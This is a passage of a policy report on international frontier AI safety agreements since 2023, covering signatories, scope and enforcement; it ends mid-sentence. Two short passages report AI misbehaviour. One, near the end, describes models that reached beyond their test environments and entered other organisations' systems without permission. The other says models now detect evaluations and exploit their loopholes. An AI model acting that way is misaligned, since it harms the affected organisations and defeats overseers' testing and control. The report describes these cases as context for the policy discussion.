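# International participation and scope of frontier AI safety agreements since 2023

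## What the agreements are and how a state or company joins one

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have made a series of agreements on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Technology companies made a set of pledges to the White House in July 2023, and the first summit declaration came that November at Bletchley Park in England. More summit declarations and company pledges followed, along with a network of government testing institutes, several codes and a treaty. Heads of government and company chiefs signed the most recent text together in Paris in November 2026. Almost all of these agreements are voluntary. Their memberships only partly overlap, and joining can mean quite different things depending on the agreement.

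### Why governments singled out frontier AI

Definitions of frontier AI usually start from the UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In it, governments described frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. They also included narrower systems whose capabilities could cause harm. The definition contains no number. Read literally, it refers to the best models of November 2023, which many ordinary models have since overtaken, so the only workable reading is a threshold that rises as the technology improves. *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), by the law firm Freshfields, gives much the same definition for the next summit but leaves out the narrower systems. Some rules instead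 set the threshold by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which is easier to check but a poorer guide to what the model can do.

The governments at Bletchley accepted that AI already posed risks in everyday areas such as housing, employment and justice. They saw particular risks in frontier models, partly because nobody fully understood the models' capabilities, which made them hard to predict. They worried about deliberate misuse and about failures of control, where a model does not act as people intend, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They considered the issue urgent because the technology was changing rapidly and investment was growing. They wanted to address the risks together because many of them cross borders. They also assigned a "particularly strong responsibility" to the developers of the most powerful systems, and companies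 have taken part alongside states in much of what followed.

### Five kinds of instrument

A government declaration is a political statement that creates no legal duty. A government that joins and then does nothing breaks no law, and no court can hear a complaint, though its reputation may suffer. States and some international organisations can join, usually at the invitation of a host that also publishes the list of participants. The UK, as chair of the Bletchley summit, recorded in its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) that the countries attending had agreed to the declaration. By contrast, individual leaders signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched in September 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) leaves it open to leaders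 of other countries.

Companies make their own pledges, usually at a government's prompting. A company joins when its chief executive signs or the host lists it as having agreed. In the pledges of May 2024, which Freshfields summarises, each company promised to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Others will therefore judge each company by a standard it wrote itself, which is hard to breach if it is vague.

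In September 2026, six American companies signed a set of commitments at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding". CBS News, in *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026), described the same standards as voluntary, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that nobody had announced any means of enforcing them. One indirect route is through the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers, because a broken public promise can amount to deception. But Duball noted that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors. Ordinary law also applies whether or not a company has signed anything. Duball mentions a class action against OpenAI over a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models,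 in which the plaintiffs allege a violation of a computer-access statute.

Cooperation between AI safety institutes is more practical and attracts less attention. The UK launched what a minister told Parliament was the world's first AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, lists its core functions as testing advanced systems, carrying out basic safety research and exchanging information with bodies at home and abroad. In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to link such institutes. A government takes part through the institute or office that does the work, so in practice it needs staff and money as well as a signature. Members undertake to share methods, information about incidents and technical resources, but they have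 no way to penalize a member that stops contributing.

Technical standards and codes give a company something more specific to be checked against. A technical standard is a specification agreed on by the members of a standards body, such as ISO. National standards organisations hold the votes at ISO, and a company "joins" only by following the standard and perhaps paying an auditor to certify that it does. If it stops following the standard, it can lose the certificate and any customers who required one. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models is closer to law. Companies choose whether to sign it, but it describes how to comply with the EU's AI Act, which sets the penalties and applies even to companies that don't sign. Those companies have to show compliance some other way.

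Only a treaty binds states in international law, and joining takes two steps. A state first signs, which signals that it intends to join and, under general treaty law, obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. It then ratifies, usually with its parliament's approval, and takes on full duties once the treaty is in force. From then on, a breach violates international law, and the other parties can raise it against the state. The only treaty in this field is the framework convention on AI from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of Europe describes it as the first internationally binding legal text on AI.

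That description is accurate about the form of the text, but the convention did not yet bind anyone in October 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and takes effect about three months after the fifth. As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* showed signatures from 20 states and the EU, and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

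### What soft law can do

Lawyers use the term soft law for written commitments that the parties do not intend to be legally binding. Declarations, company pledges and the institutes' statement of intent are all soft law, and so is a code unless a statute backs it. Soft law has no direct legal effect, but a legislature can copy it into a statute, and a judge may consider it when deciding what a careful company would have done. Negotiators also reuse it. The signatories of the November 2026 Paris Call listed the Seoul company pledges and the Call for Control among the work they were building on.

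Opinion divides on whether voluntary commitments are enough. Freshfields notes that governments have long relied on them, especially for new technologies, and that the Seoul pledges attracted both Chinese and American companies. A treaty probably could not have done that in the same time. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the harm. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a similar complaint from the French safety group CeSIA, which said the Paris Call lacked teeth.

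A company that joins the Paris Call could evade much of it without clearly breaking its word. In the version on the Dutch government's page, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers "commit" to disclose their models' known risks. They only "acknowledge" the risk that someone will strip the safeguards out of a model, which doesn't oblige them to do anything about it. They agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but the text doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate.

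### Why a count of signatories can mislead

News reports tend to give the size of an agreement as a single number, which is often less reliable than it seems, partly because the European Union may be counted as a country. The UK government's page for the Bletchley Declaration lists 29 countries represented, but one of them is the EU. According to a footnote, "countries" includes international organisations. The summit figure is therefore 28 countries and the EU, and New Zealand joined in October 2024, bringing the total to 29 countries and the EU.

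The same page does not use the word "signed", although the Australian Government used it for the same 28 countries. A government can attend a summit without accepting its text, or accept only some of the texts issued there. For the Bletchley declaration, the difference between attending and agreeing hardly matters, since those who attended also agreed. It matters more for a companion document from the following day, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), in which ten countries, the EU and a group of named companies recognised the importance of working together on tests. China is listed for the declaration but not for safety testing. Saying that "the Bletchley countries" backed cooperation on testing would therefore nearly triple the real number of countries.

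Counting countries is even harder when an agreement lists people's names. The Call for Control has 22 signatories, who represent 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) reports 22 leaders from 20 countries, while *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports 21 countries and the Commission. The second figure probably comes from subtracting von der Leyen from the 22 names without noticing that two of the others are Finns.

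Lists of signatories can also gain or lose names after launch. On 9 November 2026 the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six countries, ten companies and four civil society bodies, and described the list as still open. A day later the Dutch government's page listed nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies. Sakana AI and all four civil society bodies were missing. Both pages give 9 November as the date of signature. The wording also differs slightly. The Dutch copy and the one in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian copy does not.

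A company's signature does not show its government's position. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are on both lists for the Paris Call, but the United States is on neither. Chinese companies joined the Seoul pledges in May 2024, but China did not join the ministerial statement that 27 countries and the EU agreed to at the same summit.

### Four dimensions of scope

Scope means what an agreement covers, and it has four dimensions: the systems, the risks, the stages of development and the actors.

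An agreement may cover all AI, only general-purpose models, or only models above a threshold of capability or training compute. Open-weight models are a difficult case because anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. Developers in the Paris Call promise a way to shut down model operations "within their control", but this would not let them shut down a copy on someone else's computer.

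The risks these agreements address vary just as much. The texts about frontier AI often cover misuse for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and loss of control, where people can no longer direct or shut down a system. The Council of Europe's convention is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A state that has signed the convention and one that has joined the Call for Control have both loosely "signed up to AI safety", but their commitments may have very little in common.

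The agreements differ in which stages of development they cover. In the Call for Control, leaders ask for mandatory testing before deployment. A company could satisfy that request and still use an untested model internally for months, for example to write code or help train its successor. The shutdown promise in the Paris Call expressly covers training and internal use. The Seoul pledge not to "develop or deploy" a model whose risks are too high also applies before release, at least on paper.

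The signatories of an agreement are not always the ones who have to act on it. The first request in the Call for Control is addressed to companies, but every signatory is a political leader, so the developers who would have to do the testing have promised nothing by it. The convention raises a related difficulty because it leaves each party some choice over how to deal with private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles to companies directly. The EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures".

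### The agreements in order of date

Three of these texts appeared within seven weeks in the autumn of 2026.

| Date | Agreement | Host | Kind of instrument | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Voluntary commitments to the White House | United States | Company pledge | Major technology companies |
| October 2023 | Hiroshima process code of conduct | G7 | Code | G7 governments; companies apply it by choice |
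| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | United Kingdom | Government declaration | 28 countries and the EU at launch; 29 and the EU on the UK government page of February 2025 |
| 2 November 2023 | Bletchley statement on safety testing | United Kingdom | Joint statement of governments and companies | 10 countries, the EU and named companies, on the UK government page of the same day |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | South Korea and United Kingdom | Company pledge | 16 companies, in Freshfields' summary of 23 May 2024 |
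| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration and statement of intent on safety science | South Korea and United Kingdom | Government declaration; cooperation between institutes | 10 countries and the EU, same summary |
| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | South Korea and United Kingdom | Government declaration | 27 countries and the EU, same summary |
| September 2024 | Framework convention on AI | Council of Europe | Treaty | 20 states and the EU signed, only the EU ratified, in the Dutch Treaty Database on 23 October 2026 |
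| November 2024 | International network of safety institutes | United States | Cooperation between institutes | Government institutes |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | France | Government declaration | Governments and international organisations |
| July 2025 | Code of practice for general-purpose AI | European Commission | Code | Companies that provide general-purpose models |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | India | Government declaration | Governments and international organisations |
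| 21 September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Finland and Norway | Government declaration | 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission, on the President of the Republic of Finland's page of the same day |
| September 2026 | Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | United States | Company pledge | 6 companies, in Duball's report of 30 September 2026 |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call for AI safety and security | France | Joint declaration of governments and companies | 9 countries and 9 companies, on the Dutch government page of 10 November 2026 |

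## The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The summit produced three agreements: the declaration, a statement on safety testing and a plan for an international scientific report. A different group of governments supported each, though people often speak of them as one agreement.

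### How the UK chose its guests

The UK government planned a small summit of around 100 participants and looked for people who had "already done thinking in this area", according to its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who led the preparations with the former security official Jonathan Black, attributed the limit to the size of the venue and the wish for a focused discussion, UKTN reported in *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). Clifford expected a rough split between cabinet ministers, heads of frontier companies, academics and civil society, which meant "very tough choices about invitations", as quoted by DIGIT. About 150 people came, by the UK government's later count.

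In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) described the countries at Bletchley as those "most advanced in using" AI and said they came from every continent. Geography must have influenced the selection, because a ranking by AI use alone would hardly have included Rwanda and excluded Sweden.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guidance listed the confirmed attendees as 27 governments besides the UK, 46 universities and civil society bodies, 40 companies and industry groups, and seven multilateral organisations. Half of the 40 had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The list, published the day before the summit, wrongly included New Zealand, which had no representative there and so did not join the declaration, according to RNZ's *A.I safety commitment signed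 by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit* (2023). It also left out Chile, which took part. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024, after signing a text at the Seoul summit, according to the New Zealand Government's *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*.

Most countries are absent from the declaration because the UK did not invite them to the summit. A later UK government page, *International AI Safety Report*, lists 30 invited nations, which are the 28 that agreed to the declaration plus Mexico and New Zealand. Russia, South Africa, Pakistan and Vietnam are not on the list, and only six of the EU's 27 member states were invited in their own right. A country's absence from the declaration therefore does not indicate its view of the text.

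### The dispute over inviting China

The UK's decision to invite China to the summit was controversial. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, confirmed that China could attend parts of the summit and argued that nobody could deal with AI risks effectively without China, as CADE reported in *UK defends decision to invite China to upcoming AI safety summit*. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor and fellow party member, wrote to ask him to withdraw the invitation. She said that China had used technology to oppress its own people and that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed", according to HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*. She wanted the UK to work with its allies instead, a preference that Chatham House discussed in *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023).

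Sunak answered in a speech on 26 October (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He argued that a serious AI strategy had to involve at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers.

Truss's point about compliance was weak in this case because the declaration contains almost nothing that a government could be found to have broken. Other members of parliament had a better objection. They doubted that a rival power belonged in meetings about sensitive technology, as Reuters reported in *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*. The UK partly addressed that objection by inviting China to the general discussions and treating the talks on testing as a matter for "like-minded" governments.

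China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology. Wu shared a stage with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and called for countries to work together on the unintended harms of frontier models, according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023).

### The 28 countries and the European Union

The table groups the original participants by region. No official list of AI producers exists, so as a rough test, the last column counts a country as a producer if the guest list included an organisation from that country that trained large general-purpose models.

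| Region | Countries | Model developers on the guest list |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine, the United Kingdom; also the EU | Mistral (France), Aleph Alpha (Germany), Google DeepMind (United Kingdom, American-owned) |
| North America | Canada, the United States | Cohere (Canada); OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several others (United States) |
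| South America | Brazil, Chile | None |
| Africa | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | None |
| Middle East | Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates | Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates) |
| Asia | China, India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea | Alibaba and Tencent (China), Naver (South Korea) |
| Oceania | Australia | None |

By this test, eight of the 28 countries were producers, and the other 20 joined mainly as countries whose people would use the models. Among the eight, the United States was far ahead. All seven companies whose safety policies the UK published around the summit were American or American-owned.

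A week later, the UK government told Parliament that the 28 countries included the current leaders in AI development and a majority of the world's population and economy (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The claim is plausible, since China, India and the United States were all on the list. No other agreement on frontier AI had included all three.

### What the declaration covers

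The governments' definition of frontier AI covers general-purpose models and also "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". A narrow system is designed for a single task or a small set of tasks. The wording does not make clear whether a narrow system must also match the most advanced models of the day to count. Before the summit, the UK explained that it wanted to include narrow systems because nobody could know how general the riskiest future systems would be. But a government paper published shortly before the summit excluded some specialised tools, such as the image generator DALL·E 3, as Allen & Overy noted in *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do*. A program for designing toxins would be a more natural candidate for inclusion.

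The Bletchley Declaration first lists a broad set of concerns, including human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content, and affirms the "necessity and urgency" of addressing them. It then turns to the risks of misusing frontier AI or failing to control it, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and adds that frontier systems may amplify disinformation. The governments that agreed to the declaration, including China and the United States, accept that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional.

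The declaration refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which is milder than the host's own wording. In its introduction to the summit, the UK government wrote of "loss of control", a phrase that does not appear in the declaration. It also reported in the chair's summary that participants had found this risk particularly pressing. A chair's summary needs only the chair's approval, so it is weaker evidence than the declaration of what all 28 countries were prepared to endorse.

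The governments ask fairly little of developers, who are to meet their "particularly strong responsibility" for safety through testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". The governments also "encourage" everyone involved to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities, but do not say to whom a company should disclose these plans, or by when. Because the request concerns plans, a company could satisfy it without publishing any test results.

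The governments' promises to each other are just as loose. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop "respective risk-based policies" that may differ with each country's circumstances and laws. The EU could therefore continue with its AI Act, the United States with voluntary measures and China with its own rules without contradicting the declaration. The governments also resolved to support an international research network on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024.

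The declaration includes a paragraph on helping developing countries build their own capacity in AI. Alongside the declaration, the UK, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced an £80 million programme for responsible AI, working mainly in Africa.

### What it leaves out

The declaration does not mention military use. In its summary, the UK government acknowledged that military use had not been the main subject on either day, and pointed to a summit on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea had hosted in February 2023. The declaration does not mention open-weight models either, although participants debated whether such models endangered safety or helped it by letting outsiders inspect them.

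The declaration has no means of enforcement. No body checks what governments do, and governments do not have to report on their progress. In *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*, ITPro complained of a clear lack of steps towards regulation.

Participants at Bletchley also discussed stronger measures. Several thought that governments would eventually have to turn the voluntary commitments into law. One participant suggested presuming that a model is dangerous until its developer proves otherwise, which would create "gates" that it must pass before release. Others wanted governments to test models early in training, or to set standards for how often a machine may fail or surprise its operators. Another proposal was that any AI running critical infrastructure should have an infallible off-switch. The UK recorded all of these ideas as matters for later summits,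 without saying which countries supported or opposed them.

### The second day's statement on safety testing

On 2 November a smaller group met to discuss testing. The UK government's page lists ten countries and the EU: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It also lists ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. It does not list China, India, Brazil or any of the summit's African and Middle Eastern participants. Alibaba and Tencent, which were on the summit's guest list, are also absent.

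Accounts differ on whether China took part in the second day's talks. Sandle, Coulter and colleagues reported for Reuters that day that Chinese representatives did not. The next day, Reuters reported, China's science ministry said that Wu had attended the meeting, although he was absent from the handshakes and the group photograph. The ministry would not explain why China had not backed the testing agreement, and the British government declined to comment on individual countries. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said beforehand that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions. It seems most likely that Wu attended and that the UK preferred not to publicise it.

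The participants acknowledged that new models should be rigorously assessed before and after deployment. They left developers responsible for designing and running their own tests. Governments recognised that they had an "increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders evaluated models developed within their borders. Since most frontier developers were American, most of that work would fall to the United States. Governments that tested a model planned to share the results, if they could do so safely, with other countries where it would be used, which could in principle include countries outside the group. They also planned to exchange staff and work towards common methods.

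National security comes up several times here but never in the declaration. This may help explain why the group was smaller, since governments are more selective about whom they discuss weapons-related capabilities with.

Sunak called the result a "landmark agreement" under which governments and companies would test new models before release. The joint statement is more cautious. Its participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, but it does not oblige companies to hand over models or hold back those that do badly. The firmest promise, that companies would support independent evaluation of the next version of their models, appears in the chair's summary and the government's report to Parliament but not in the joint statement. Axios noted in *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) that it was unclear which models governments would test, or when.

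Six months later, the same ten countries and the EU built on the testing statement in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024).

### The safety policies that companies published beforehand

The UK had already sought something more specific from the companies. In September 2023, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, asked leading developers to set out their safety policies. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published replies on 27 October. Inflection also published one, bringing the total to seven.

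The request covered nine areas, which the government listed in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Three were evaluating models, protecting their weights from theft, and giving outsiders a way to report vulnerabilities. Another five asked how companies shared information, labelled AI-generated material, prevented misuse, audited their training data and chose their research on risks. The last was "responsible capability scaling", in which a company decides in advance which dangers it will watch for as its models improve, and at what level of dangerous capability it will slow down or pause.

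Alongside the replies, the government published a paper of suggested practices, which it said was a point of reference and not mandatory policy. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the companies' replies with these practices in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*. They gave each company two points for each of 42 practices it clearly met, one for a "maybe" and none for a failure. Anthropic scored 82% of the possible points, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

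Only Anthropic had published a policy on capability scaling. None of the six companies invited outsiders to assess its training data, and none had a plan to withdraw a model rapidly in the worst cases of misuse. All six met the practice of conducting safety research, though the reviewers suspected its wording was too vague to mean much. Meta lost points mainly on securing model weights and monitoring misuse, both of which are hard for a company that lets people download its models.

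A "maybe" earned half marks, so Anthropic's 82% does not mean that it met 82% of the practices, although the reviewers sometimes wrote as if it did. They also worked quickly and graded what companies had written about themselves, which may differ from what the companies did. The scoring was possible only because the UK had published specific practices and asked the companies about the same nine areas, and the declaration offered no similar basis for scoring governments.

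The part about capability scaling has lasted longest. METR found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published policies of this kind by December 2025, including the original six but not Inflection. The UK's request only partly explains this, since Anthropic's policy predated the summit and sixteen companies promised at Seoul to write such policies.

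### The International AI Safety Report

The third agreement at Bletchley was to produce a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. The UK asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. Under the terms in the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report* (2023), the writers would summarise existing research without recommending policies, and a panel of national representatives would advise them. The declaration's countries and Mexico backed the plan. Mexico was not on the attendee list and may have joined from outside the summit, as the terms allowed for "other partner countries".

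Sunak said the idea came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but the resemblance is only partial. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, while Bengio's writers have full discretion over their text and the national representatives give technical feedback. This makes the report quicker to produce and harder for governments to weaken, but also easier for them to disown.

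The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member of the panel for the second edition. The 29 are the countries of the declaration without the United States, plus Mexico and New Zealand. In July 2025 the UK government still listed an American member, Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce.

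The Trump administration declined to back the 2026 edition, while 30 governments and international organisations did, including China, the UK and the EU, according to TIME's *AI could reshape clinical trials and the business of pharma*. China, whose place at Bletchley had been controversial, remained involved throughout. Bengio said American officials had commented on earlier drafts. It is unclear whether they objected to the content or were pulling back from international agreements, as the United States was doing elsewhere at the time.

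Backing the report commits a government to very little. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state in a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. American experts also remained heavily involved. Several of the senior advisers work at American universities, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed drafts. The practical loss is that policymakers in the United States, which has the most frontier developers, have no official stake in the findings. The UK's institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, now share the secretariat, so the report does not depend on American staff.

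Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Testing under the Bletchley plan could therefore miss a dangerous capability even if every government in the testing group did what it said it would.

### Complaints that the summit was too narrow

Critics objected to the summit's narrow focus and its guest list. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* that, weeks before the summit, people were calling for it to look beyond frontier AI. Axios reported that civil society groups that attended urged governments to prioritize regulating "well established harms" to people's rights and daily lives. In RUSI's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, Stephanie Hare argued that preparatory events could not replace the expertise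 of trade unions, human rights groups and others who knew where AI was already doing damage, for instance in policing and healthcare. Executives of medium-sized technology companies were frustrated that they could not take part because industry invitations went to the companies with the largest models.

The organisers replied that other bodies, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, were already working on bias, misinformation and job losses, and that the summit should not duplicate their work. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit summary of pre-summit engagement*, they had consulted widely beforehand, including at four official events with British institutions, and had "welcomed discussion on the broadest possible impacts of AI". The chair's summary records that participants disagreed about which risks to address first but thought that work on frontier risks did not exclude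 work on present ones.

The organisers had a reasonable case for focusing on frontier AI, since a two-day meeting on everything would probably have produced less. The declaration also acknowledges everyday harms, although its agenda for action concerns only the frontier. Bengio and colleagues later made a similar choice when they dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects from the 2026 report, partly to avoid overlapping with a new UN scientific panel, but they kept a chapter on jobs.

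The reply is less convincing about who was invited. Hare's claim that civil society was "noticeably absent" proved overstated when the full list came out, since it included critics of the industry such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. But none of the 46 academic and civil society bodies was a trade union, although the summit's organisers had named mass automation as one of the risks of AI.

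## Company pledges made to the White House in 2023 and 2026

Seven companies made pledges to the Biden White House in July 2023, and others joined later. When the UK asked developers for their safety policies that September, several of them had already promised the US government much the same things. In September 2026, six companies made a new, much shorter set of promises to President Trump.

### What companies promised in 2023

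The first seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023. Apple followed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16. All are American except Cohere, which is Canadian, and Stability AI, which is British.

All of them made essentially the same eight commitments, which Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set out as follows:

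1. Have people inside and outside the company try to make models misbehave, a practice known as red-teaming.
2. Share information about risks with governments and other companies.
3. Protect unreleased model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, including theft by insiders.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses.
5. Develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated sound and images.
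6. Publish what models can do, where they fall short and what people should and should not use them for.
7. Research risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy.
8. Develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, and help workers, students and citizens adapt to the technology.

Red-teamers were to give particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, bias, and a model's ability to control physical equipment or copy itself. The companies said they intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues took effect. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the pledges.

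In July 2023 the companies limited their pledges to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", giving GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. This exempted every model then on sale. It would also have exempted new models from companies some way behind the leaders, including most of those that joined in September. The White House therefore changed the clause for the September group to compare each company's new models with its own best existing model.

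The word "current" is ambiguous in both versions. If it refers to the date of signing, ordinary models passed the threshold long ago, and the pledge now covers almost every major model. If it refers to the date of each release, a company could release a model slightly weaker than the best existing one without the pledge applying to it.

### Whether companies kept the promises

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the original text. The three indicators for the commitment on model weights, for example, are whether the company stores its weights securely, has a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. The researchers searched what each company had published up to the end of 2024 and gave it a point for each indicator that the documents showed it had met. They did not use leaks or press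 reports.

Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 76% of them. Random scoring would produce agreement on about half, so the scoring involved a good deal of judgement. The whole team then settled the disagreements. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording, such as the promise to protect children. Meta was given the point for that promise because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

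The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect the gap arose because the promises suited the first group's business better. Some of the later signatories hardly develop models, so a promise to protect model weights hardly applies to them.

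Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The next lowest averages were 34% for rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses and 35% for red-teaming. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they had tested for every danger on the list. They were also the only two that demonstrably shared non-public information with the government, through testing agreements with its AI safety institute. The highest average, 92% for watermarking, is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models automatically got full marks. The eight that did make them averaged 84%.

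### What public documents can show

A zero in this study means the researchers found no published proof. The company may still have done the work, and only the sixth commitment required it to publish anything.

A company's silence is stronger evidence of inaction for some promises than for others. A company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it in detail, so the 17% for model weights is weak evidence that security was bad. But a reward scheme attracts no reports if nobody has heard of it, so the 34% for that promise probably does reflect what companies were doing.

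Companies earned points for describing a practice in public, whether or not the practice worked or the pledge caused it. Anthropic and OpenAI might well have red-teamed their models anyway. Without a score from before July 2023, nobody can tell how much the pledges changed companies' behavior.

Wang and colleagues did not accept some companies' claims that they had kept their pledges. Salesforce cited its reward scheme for people who find security flaws, but did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems. Meta counted publicly released material as "information sharing". Wang and colleagues recommended that future pledges use precise wording, give different tasks to different kinds of company, and require public reports on each company's actions, perhaps six months after signing.

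### The accord of September 2026

Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the "super intelligence" in the title is Trump's new term for AI in general, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it.

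The six were Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. All the companies except xAI had also signed in 2023. By December the White House was listing SpaceX, another Musk company, in place of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, among the first to sign in 2023, did not sign this time, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to the text.

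Zuckerberg came up with the idea and circulated the draft, according to reports collected in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The idea grew out of a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping the week before. Huang gathered support among the other guests, and he and administration officials reportedly helped with the wording.

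The companies had a pressing reason to act, because in the preceding months Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that models under test had reached beyond their test environments. Mascellino notes that Anthropic reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission.

The accord is a page long, plus signatures, and consists mainly of four layers of control:

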